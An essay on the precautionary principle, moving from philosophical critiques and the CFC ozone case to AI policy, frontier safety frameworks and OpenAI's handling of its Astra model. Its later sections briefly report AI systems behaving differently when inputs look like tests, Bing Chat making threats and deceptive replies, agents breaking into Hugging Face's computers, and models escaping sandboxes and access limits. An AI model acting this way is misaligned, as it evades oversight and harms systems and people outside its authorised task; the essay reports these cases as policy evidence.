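People have appealed to the precautionary principle over climate change, nuclear power, medicines and, more recently, artificial intelligence, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that any version has three parts: the harm it covers, the evidence it requires, and the remedy it prescribes. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes three well-known formulations, which divide up as follows:

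| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, even without full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Harm to human health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established the cause | Take precautionary measures |
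| A version that the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses (2015) | A catastrophe | A scientifically plausible way for the activity to cause it | End the activity or restrict it significantly |

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, states a *weak precautionary principle*, because it rules out one excuse for delay without requiring anybody to act. The Wingspread Statement, which came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners in Wisconsin, is stronger in two ways. It covers any harm, not just serious harm, and it calls for action without requiring that the action be cost-effective. Stefánsson (2019) points out in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that versions without that requirement can require precautions that a standard cost-benefit analysis would reject.

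Many advocates also want to shift the burden of proof to whoever proposes a risky activity. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, lists this shift among the principle's usual components. A rule of either kind is a *strong precautionary principle*.

These differences would have mattered for ozone. In 1974 Molina and Rowland described a plausible way for CFCs to cause a catastrophe, so Steel's example would have required governments to end or restrict every major use of CFCs at once. The Wingspread Statement would have required some action, and the ban on aerosols might have satisfied it. The Rio Declaration would have allowed governments to do nothing about refrigerators until somebody found a cost-effective measure.

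### Whether the weak version is empty

One criticism of the weak version is that nobody disagrees with it. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, so hardly anyone claims that governments should wait until they are certain of a threat before taking precautions.

Manufacturers spent years arguing that governments should wait for better proof before restricting CFCs further. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on the remaining uses, but the next administration let the plan lapse. An official who accepted the Rio principle could not have defended that by citing uncertainty alone. So even this weak version of the precautionary principle rules out one argument for delay, and people sometimes need reminding of it.

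The Rio principle does not help with the next decision, how much to do. Before the Montreal meeting, American negotiators wanted to cut CFCs by up to 95%, while the Europeans at first preferred a freeze. Each side could have claimed to be following the principle. To choose between the two positions, negotiators needed estimates of the damage and the costs. They would have needed the same estimates to judge whether a measure was "cost-effective", the term the principle uses.

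### Whether the strong version forbids everything

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, has made the best-known criticism of the strong version. He argues that most decisions carry risks on every side, so a rule against creating risks rules out every option. *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* quotes him as saying that the principle "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between". The essay *Precautions & nature* also calls the principle incoherent, but only in its strongest forms.

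CFCs illustrate the problem because manufacturers introduced them as a precaution. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs removed that danger but created another that nobody foresaw. Most of the gases that replaced them burn easily or warm the climate. If any threat of harm requires precautionary measures, a regulator must restrict both CFCs and their replacements, and also prevent the food poisoning that would follow without refrigerators.

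Asthma inhalers posed the same dilemma on a smaller scale. Many used CFCs to deliver the drug, so a complete ban would have harmed patients, while exempting inhalers would have harmed the ozone layer. The treaty's members allowed CFCs in inhalers until companies had developed alternatives. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe a similar choice over nitrites in cured meat, which prevent botulism but can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 American regulators kept the nitrites, reduced the permitted amount, and required producers to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no detectable amount of the cancer-causing chemicals.

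Sunstein's argument works against any version of the precautionary principle that covers every harm, including the Wingspread Statement read literally. It works less well against versions that cover only catastrophes. Losing much of the ozone layer would have endangered people everywhere for generations, whereas a leaking refrigerator endangers a household. A rule limited to global catastrophes would therefore have restricted CFCs and permitted the replacements. But such a rule doesn't help when either choice could lead to a catastrophe.

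### Peterson's claim of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson makes a more technical argument in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proves two theorems meant to show that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. In each, he derives a contradiction from a version of the principle and conditions that he thinks any rational decision must satisfy.

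One of the theorems concerns a version that compares only the total chance of catastrophe. If two policies are equally likely to lead to a fatal outcome, this version treats them as equally good. Suppose two ozone policies each carry a 10% chance of disaster:

| | Chance of a million deaths | Chance of 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9% | 1% |
| Policy B | 1% | 9% |

Policy A is obviously better because it makes the worse disaster less likely. Peterson's condition that lowering the chance of a worse outcome improves a policy contradicts the claim that A and B are equally good. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that these two assumptions produce the contradiction without the others Peterson used. But Stewart concedes that an advocate of precaution might not accept that the policies are equally good. That claim is easy to give up, since nobody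 negotiating over ozone had to treat a 5% loss and a 50% loss as the same.

Peterson's other theorem uses a more plausible version of the principle. If two policies could each lead to an equally bad catastrophe and neither risk is negligible, people should reject one if it is sufficiently more likely to cause the catastrophe. Peterson also assumes that some change in the chance of ordinary benefits can balance some change in the chance of a catastrophe. He adds two standard assumptions, that people can rank all their options and that they never prefer one option to another that does at least as well whatever happens. The principle and these three assumptions cannot all be true.

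Stewart reduces this theorem to a direct conflict as well. The principle forbids ever choosing the policy that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, but anyone who accepts trade-offs believes that choosing it is permissible in at least one case.

In 1987 the negotiators made such a trade. An immediate, complete ban on CFCs would have protected the ozone layer better than a 50% cut over eleven years, but substitutes for many uses were not ready. They accepted a higher chance of serious ozone loss to keep refrigerators running and persuade more countries to sign. If Peterson's version had bound them, and the difference in risk was large enough, they would have had to reject the treaty in favour of a ban that few governments would have accepted.

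Boyer-Kassem makes three objections to Peterson:

- Peterson assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, but many advocates think precaution matters most when they cannot. Boyer-Kassem quotes a paper that gives ozone loss from CFCs as an example of a harm that took people by surprise.
- The assumption about trade-offs contradicts the main idea of the principle, which is that some outcomes are too bad for any ordinary benefit to outweigh. It is no surprise that adding it produces a contradiction.
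- Peterson's version compares only the single most likely route to catastrophe under each policy.

To see the last problem, suppose a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can use one of two methods. The first could kill them in five ways, each with a 10% chance, and at most one of the five can happen. The second could kill them in only one way, with a 20% chance. The second method is safer, because the total chance of death is 20% rather than 50%. But if the team followed a rule that compares the chance of each way separately, they would choose the first, because 10% is less than 20%.

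Stewart's version avoids this mistake by counting together all the situations that lead to the catastrophe. It also needs only one acceptable trade-off, not a general scale on which people can compare deaths with money. Stewart doubts that the principle can help people much when they have no idea what might go wrong. The ozone case supports this view, because nobody in the 1930s suspected that CFCs were harmful, so no rule that starts from a threat would have applied to them.

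The theorems therefore prove less than Peterson's title suggests. They show that an absolute ban on extra catastrophic risk is incompatible with trading that risk against anything else. Supporters of such a ban presumably know this already. Everyone else can keep a weaker rule that allows some trade-offs, but deciding how many to allow is difficult.

Peterson would keep precaution as a rule about what to believe. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, this includes preferring false positives over false negatives and considering the views of all the experts. This rule might have helped in the early 1980s, when NASA's software flagged the low ozone readings over Antarctica as errors. It would have required scientists to investigate the readings sooner as a possible danger, without prescribing how governments should respond.

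### A rule that allows both trade-offs and caution

Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. People first keep only the options that would be best at one or more of the probabilities they consider reasonable. They then judge each remaining option at whichever of those probabilities is least favourable to it, and choose the one with the best average result.

Suppose that serious ozone loss would cause 1,000 units of damage, and that experts put the chance of it at between 1% and 5%. Halving CFCs would cost 10 units and reduce the damage to 400. Ending them would cost 60 and prevent all of it.

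| | Average cost at 1% | Average cost at 5% | Worst possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Halve CFCs | 14 | 30 | 410 |
| End CFCs | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Ending CFCs is never the cheapest option in this range, so the rule eliminates it. Halving them costs at most 30 on average, while doing nothing costs up to 50, so the rule selects halving. If new evidence moved the experts' range to between 5% and 50%, the rule would eliminate doing nothing instead. At 50%, halving CFCs would cost 210 on average and ending them 60, so the rule would select ending them.

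The figures are invented, but governments changed course in much the same way between 1987 and 1990. The rule's main weakness is that someone has to decide which probabilities are reasonable, and an interested party can change the answer by widening the range.

### Repairs for catastrophic risks

Other writers have tried to save the principle by limiting it to the worst threats. The hardest test for their proposals is a response that could itself cause a catastrophe, such as one suggested during the ozone debate. In 1991 Ralph Cicerone and two colleagues calculated that aircraft might shrink the Antarctic hole by releasing about 50,000 tonnes of ethane or propane a year, which would react with the chlorine before it could destroy ozone. Nobody carried out the plan, and when the researchers later added a chemical reaction missing from their first model, they found that the gas might enlarge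 the hole instead.

**Maximin, with conditions.** *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the last table, it selects ending CFCs even if the chance of serious loss is tiny. Used everywhere, it would stop people from crossing the road. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, argued in 2006 that it is reasonable only when four conditions hold:

- people have no reliable probabilities;
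- they care little about what they could gain beyond the worst outcome that maximin guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes;
- all the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Spray cans met these conditions well in the late 1970s because people could use deodorant without CFCs. Refrigerators were a harder case because people cared a great deal about keeping food and vaccines cold.

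Maximin favours doing nothing over the ethane plan, because the worst outcome of releasing the gas was a larger hole, while without the gas the hole would slowly heal as CFCs disappeared. If doing nothing might also have destroyed most of the world's ozone, no option would have guaranteed an acceptable result, and Gardiner's conditions would not have held. Anyone who still used maximin would have had to choose the option whose worst outcome was slightly less bad, even if that outcome was a thousand times more likely than the other.

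**Proportionality.** Steel sets two tests for a precaution. The version of the principle that justifies it must not also condemn it, and among the precautions that pass this test, the cheapest is preferable. Phasing out CFCs gradually does well on both, because nobody had a plausible account of how it would cause a catastrophe and the exemptions kept its costs down.

The ethane plan fails the first test if a plausible mechanism is enough evidence, since both the hole and the damage from the gas had one. If its supporters had demanded stronger evidence, such as direct measurements, the hole would have counted as a threat but the danger from the gas would not, because nobody had released the gas yet. An untried response can therefore pass Steel's first test if people set the evidence requirement badly. The second test works better here because governments were already phasing out CFCs and didn't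 need a risky extra measure.

Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle but accepts a version for catastrophic risks. Regulators should take unlikely catastrophes seriously, count indirect effects such as panic, and pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance. If regulators cannot estimate the probabilities at all, they may sometimes use maximin, provided it doesn't cost too much. The Montreal Protocol easily fits this principle, because the cuts were cheap compared with the possible damage.

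When the response is dangerous, his principle requires regulators to estimate the catastrophes on both sides and to insure against both. Someone considering the ethane plan would have had to estimate how likely the gas was to make the hole worse, and how much worse. This is the most practical of the repairs, but it is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis with some extra caution, so it offers little to people who think such analysis is the problem.

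**Avoiding ruin.** In 2014 Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former trader, and several colleagues argued that cost-benefit analysis fails when a loss would be total and permanent. A gambler who loses everything cannot continue playing, however good the odds are. The same applies to a society that keeps taking small risks of destroying itself. If the chance of ruin is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of surviving for 1,000 years is only

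0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Taleb and colleagues would therefore forbid activities that might cause global ruin unless their supporters can show that they are safe. They leave local dangers, including nuclear accidents, to ordinary risk management. CFCs spread worldwide and last for decades, so they fit the argument better than most pollutants.

The ethane plan called for deliberately changing the atmosphere, so the rule would probably have blocked it. But the rule gives no clear answer if doing nothing could also end in ruin. The sensible choice is then the one with the lowest total chance of ruin over time, and finding it requires the probabilities that the rule was meant to make unnecessary. The calculation also assumes that the risk continues year after year. A society that takes a 1 in 1,000 risk once, to end a larger one, has a 99.9% chance of surviving it.

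### How many alarms proved false

Critics also say precaution leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collected cases in which governments had acted too late. While preparing it, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless regulation. According to Hansen and Tickner, they received no suitable ones.

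Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then went looking for such examples. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 alarms that somebody had called false. Most of these came from a few books by critics of regulation. An alarm counted as a regulatory false positive only if a government had imposed measures and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the suspected risk was not real. The 88 cases divide as follows:

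| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| No government had regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution created another risk | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

Ozone depletion is among the 28 real risks. A book published in 1994, seven years after the treaty, called it a false alarm.

The four false positives were the swine flu programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and the extra maize farmers planted in 1971 because officials expected a crop disease to return. Hansen and Tickner do not think all four decisions were mistakes at the time. For example, saccharin had caused cancer in rats, and scientists found only later that the mechanism did not seem to apply to people. The swine flu programme led to more than 4,100 lawsuits, and the settlements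 and legal costs probably came to about as much as the government had spent directly on the programme.

The low figure of four false alarms out of 88 depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Only 32 alarms had a clear verdict of real or false, and 4 of those, or one in eight, were false. If all the unsettled alarms also proved false, the total would be 36 out of 64, or more than half. That is unlikely, but the study cannot rule it out.

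Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria made false alarms hard to find. He says Hansen and colleagues sometimes treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes, so a non-existent risk could count as real. Their list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which American food regulators regard as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

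It is also much harder to prove that a danger is unreal than to prove that it is real. A harmful chemical eventually makes people ill, but the only evidence that a chemical is harmless comes from studies that find no harm, and there may be few of those if a ban has ended its use. Hansen and Tickner report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The definition also leaves out regulations that cost far too much to reduce a small but real risk, which many critics object to.

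The way the researchers found their cases could bias the result in either direction. Critics had chosen most of the examples because they believed them to be false alarms, so the list should contain more false alarms than a random sample of regulations would. If only four cases on such a list prove to be false alarms, the critics' evidence is weaker than they claimed. But writers also prefer famous disputes, so the list probably omits unnecessary rules that officials quietly withdrew or that burdened a small industry nobody wrote about.

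Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. They did not count missed dangers in the same way, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules the 88 alarms came from, so their cases cannot establish this. A fairer test would start with every precautionary rule a regulator adopted in a given period and follow each for several decades, whether or not anybody complained about it.

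## AI policy and the evidence dilemma

Scientists can study a chemical for decades because it stays the same. But by the time researchers have measured the harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, its developer has often replaced it with a more capable one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the resulting choice the *evidence dilemma* in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

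More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It covers *general-purpose AI*, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. It concentrates on dangers from the most capable systems, such as helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons or operating outside anyone's control.

### Why the evidence comes late

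Tests before release are a poor guide to how AI models behave afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Some models also behave differently when their input looks like a test, so evaluators can miss a dangerous capability.

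Outsiders know much less about AI systems than developers do. Companies don't disclose many details of their training data and internal tests, and they use more capable systems themselves than they offer to the public. Independent scientists can't build their own copy, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing at about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

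Governments also usually take years to draft and pass a major law, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Even the International AI Safety Report covers evidence only up to December 2025. Eight months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help.

A government can also choose the wrong remedy for a real threat, which is a different mistake from acting on a false alarm. Some rules apply only to models that developers trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which was once a fair guide to capability. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power each time it answers a question, so a model exempt from these rules may be more dangerous than lawmakers expected.

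Bengio and colleagues describe what companies and governments are doing and how well it seems to work, but they do not recommend policies or say how to resolve the dilemma. An earlier edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), likewise left policymakers to judge how cautious to be about ambiguous risks. Ministers still have to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a measure, which depends on what the measure costs and how easily the government could undo it.

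### How much evidence to require

Some researchers think that demanding evidence can do harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of proof makes evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and have little reason to release it. Their example is Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes produced threats and deceptive replies. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers could not learn from them.

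Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that any particular danger from AI is real, and an argument for delay can be sound even if the person making it profits.

Their distinction between two kinds of rule is more useful. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a certain model. *Process regulation* governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register their models with the government. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

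Casper and colleagues list 15 such rules, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United States one. Most of these measures are close to no-regret moves, but some are more burdensome than others. Registering a model takes a little paperwork, while an independent risk assessment takes skilled staff and may delay a release. Casper and colleagues say that the major developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures.

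One article that Casper and colleagues criticize was published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, and 16 colleagues. Bommasani's group argued that policies should meet a high standard of evidence if they commit a government heavily. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposals too vague and object that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry.

But Bommasani and others who share his view want governments to first adopt policies that produce evidence, rather than wait passively, so that later decisions rest on more than guesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends several such policies. Supporters of the approach would encourage companies to let outsiders test models before release, and make them disclose more about their safety practices. They would also protect independent researchers, who may break a company's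 terms of service when they test its safeguards.

California has followed roughly this course. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced models, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The state later passed a law requiring developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be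 a normal technology. A later essay in the series, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification, especially where a less restrictive measure would also deal with the risk.

### Where the three positions part

These writers agree more than their rhetoric suggests. All of them want governments to learn more about AI, and Casper also lists most of the measures Bommasani's allies recommend. Few people would object to fixing the software of hospitals and power stations, because criminals attack it with or without AI.

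Researchers disagree about when to restrict a model because of a harm that nobody has yet observed. Bommasani's group would require strong evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor would first look for a milder alternative. Casper and colleagues say that limited understanding is a legitimate reason to postpone such a restriction but "not necessarily decisive", which leaves more room to act on a suspicion.

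This disagreement depends partly on how much time there will be to act once the evidence is clear. Governments can start with mild rules and tighten them if AI does its damage gradually, as CFCs did, but not if the first clear evidence is a disaster. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record had helped reassure engineers who should have heeded safety warnings.

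Resilience also takes time to build, so work on it can start too late. In early 2020 Britain could not copy South Korea's mass testing because it had not expanded its laboratories in time. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old software can't wait for proof that AI has made that software easier to attack. People who prefer resilience to restrictions therefore have a strong reason to want the work to start now.

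The writers also differ over probabilities. Casper and colleagues quote *AI Snake Oil*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI as meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate them. Nobody can check such estimates the way weather forecasters check theirs. But a government that decides against a restriction still acts as if the danger were too unlikely to justify it. The government may be right, but it has made an unstated judgement about probability.

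### If-then commitments

People who disagree about whether a dangerous capability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to adopt specified safeguards if a specified capability appears. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security, restrict access to a model and monitor its use if the model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

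Such commitments are the core of documents called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Sixteen developers promised to write them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The 2025 versions included these triggers:

| Developer and level | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Add safeguards and security controls |
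| OpenAI, Critical | The model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet a higher standard |
| Anthropic, AI Safety Level 3 | The model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse | Meet stricter standards for security, release or both |

Unlike the 1% and 10% thresholds for asteroids, these triggers depend on what a model can do, and the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on the probability of harm. This avoids an argument about probabilities that nobody can settle, but it leaves the developer to decide what "meaningfully" or "substantially" means.

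The trigger also has to come early enough for the safeguards to be ready. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs two months to build the safeguards. A model could reach the dangerous level just after one test, and the company would not find out until the next test. To be safe, the company must start building them at a warning level that its models reach at least five months before the dangerous one. Some frameworks include such a margin, but Bengio and colleagues find that they vary in how often developers test and how wide the margin is.

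Bengio and colleagues are cautious about how well the frameworks work. There are no standard external audits, and a study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies had kept some better than others.

### Acting without proof of a biological danger

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High capability. The company applied the safeguards for that level anyway, as a precaution.

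OpenAI's safeguards for the model included training it to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and sending suspicious requests to experts for review, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune quotes an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". The next month, OpenAI took the same precaution with its new flagship model, according to the *GPT-5* system card. Other developers also added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a similar danger.

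The cost-loss rule supports this kind of precaution. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million, counting the legitimate biology questions that the model refuses, and would prevent half the damage from an attack that would otherwise do $1 trillion of harm. They are worth their cost if the chance of such an attack is above

0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability. But the safeguards are a small burden compared with a pandemic, and OpenAI can relax them if the danger proves unreal. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a reasonable basis for adding safeguards, but a poor one for banning a model outright, since developers can hardly ever prove that a capable model has no dangerous use. A rule that banned models on that basis would have the same weakness as the strongest versions of the precautionary principle.

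It is harder to know whether the safeguards worked. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the system card, objects that OpenAI did not say clearly whether it had met its own High standard for security. The reviewer adds that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim to have met it.

### What a laboratory trial could and could not show

Most evidence about AI and biology had come from written tests, in which leading models outscored experts. A high score does not show that a model would help untrained people in a laboratory, because they may ask the wrong questions or fail to put the answers into practice. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most about ten participants.

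*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial. The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

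Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%.

When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around this estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Even a moderate benefit could matter because it would compound across tasks. If a project required three independent tasks, and AI made success on each 1.4 times as likely, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely.

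In the trial, access to the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. That is reassuring, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions in 2025 were a false alarm. The trial did not measure whether the models would help someone with some training, or whether they would help with other parts of an attack, such as planning and obtaining materials. The average novice may also be a poor guide to the danger, because an attack needs only one person who succeeds.

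The precautions would not have been a mistake even if the trial had found no benefit, because OpenAI had to decide in July 2025 and the results did not appear until February 2026. By then developers had released more capable models, so the trial provided little evidence about whether the safeguards were still needed. Repeating the trial with each major generation of models would cost very little compared with the decisions it could inform.

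### Astra and the Critical level

In August 2026 OpenAI faced a more expensive decision about GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

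OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

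By then OpenAI was also dealing with an incident from July, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company responded to the two developments together. OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model gets rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

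OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone required extra computing equal to about 20% of that used by the work being monitored. The monitoring system includes its own small if-then commitment. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Treating an alarm as true until somebody disproves it is reasonable here because pausing one task causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

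On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that it might have seen the answers during training, so it wrote another test using 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In other tests, it broke out of the protective layer of a well-defended web browser and gained full control of an operating system.

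The precaution of 7 August was therefore right about the capability, but nobody can know whether it prevented a catastrophe. The case also shows that pausing is useful when evidence arrives quickly. Astronomers might have had to wait until 2028 to learn where 2024 YR4 was going, but OpenAI could run more tests and know within weeks.

OpenAI judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release, with only a small group of testers given access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first. In tests designed to get round its restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). OpenAI has other defences, including automatic filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so refusals don't have to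 stop every attempt.

### Whether the triggers bind

Astra is the best test so far of whether a developer will keep an expensive if-then commitment. OpenAI slowed down but let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical designation. This may have been consistent with its framework, which required a halt only until the safeguards were good enough. But OpenAI itself wrote that standard, judged that it had met it, and decided when to resume.

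The triggers also missed the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing, when no OpenAI model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not been monitoring every internal run in which models could use software tools. An actual break-in, as well as the commitment, prompted the two-week pause.

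Anthropic, another leading developer, weakened its commitment before facing such a test. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for this change. Suppose a pause would cost each of five companies $2 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If all five pause, and this prevents the catastrophe, the trigger for the group is $10 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 1%. If one company pauses alone and the others soon build similar systems, its pause might prevent only 5% of the loss. Its trigger would then be

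2 ÷ (0.05 × 1,000) = 4%.

A company that pauses alone may also lose its influence over how the others behave. But competition is likely to be fiercest when companies are most tempted to skip safety work, so a promise that lapses when rivals are close is likely to lapse when people most need its protection. The drawbacks of pausing alone are a better argument for a joint commitment, or a law that binds every developer, than for each company to drop its own promise.

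OpenAI's later decisions suggest that a company may stop even when stopping is expensive. In September 2026 it paused more training and testing after an agent got past controls on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Both decisions followed visible failures and came at a time of intense public attention, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop because of a forecast alone.

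### Where the comparison with asteroids fails

When the asteroid 2024 YR4 seemed to threaten the Earth, three centres separately calculated the chance of impact and got similar answers. Experts on AI have no agreed method for calculating the chance of a catastrophe, and their estimates differ far more. If a rule required governments to act at a 1% chance, people would argue instead about whether the chance had reached 1%.

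The possible impact also had a date, so engineers could count back from it to set their deadlines. Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will cause a catastrophe, so nobody can work out the commitment deadline this way. If-then commitments partly solve this by tying action to a capability instead of a date, much as the Thames plan ties it to water levels. But the river rises by millimetres a year, while OpenAI's view of Astra changed within days. An AI developer therefore needs a wider safety margin than London's engineers do.

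Finally, unlike astronomers tracking asteroids, AI developers have a financial stake in what they find. A developer measures the danger of its own product, decides whether the result crosses a threshold it set itself, and loses revenue if it does. This gives it a reason to test less thoroughly or interpret the results generously. It could also have a reason to overstate the danger, since an alarming label makes a model look powerful.

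Independent tests would help with both problems, but only if the testers can examine models that companies use internally and can publish what they find. OpenAI promised outside testing of Astra but chose which safety organisations would take part. When Casper and colleagues surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none fully required developers to have an independent assessment of their most advanced systems.
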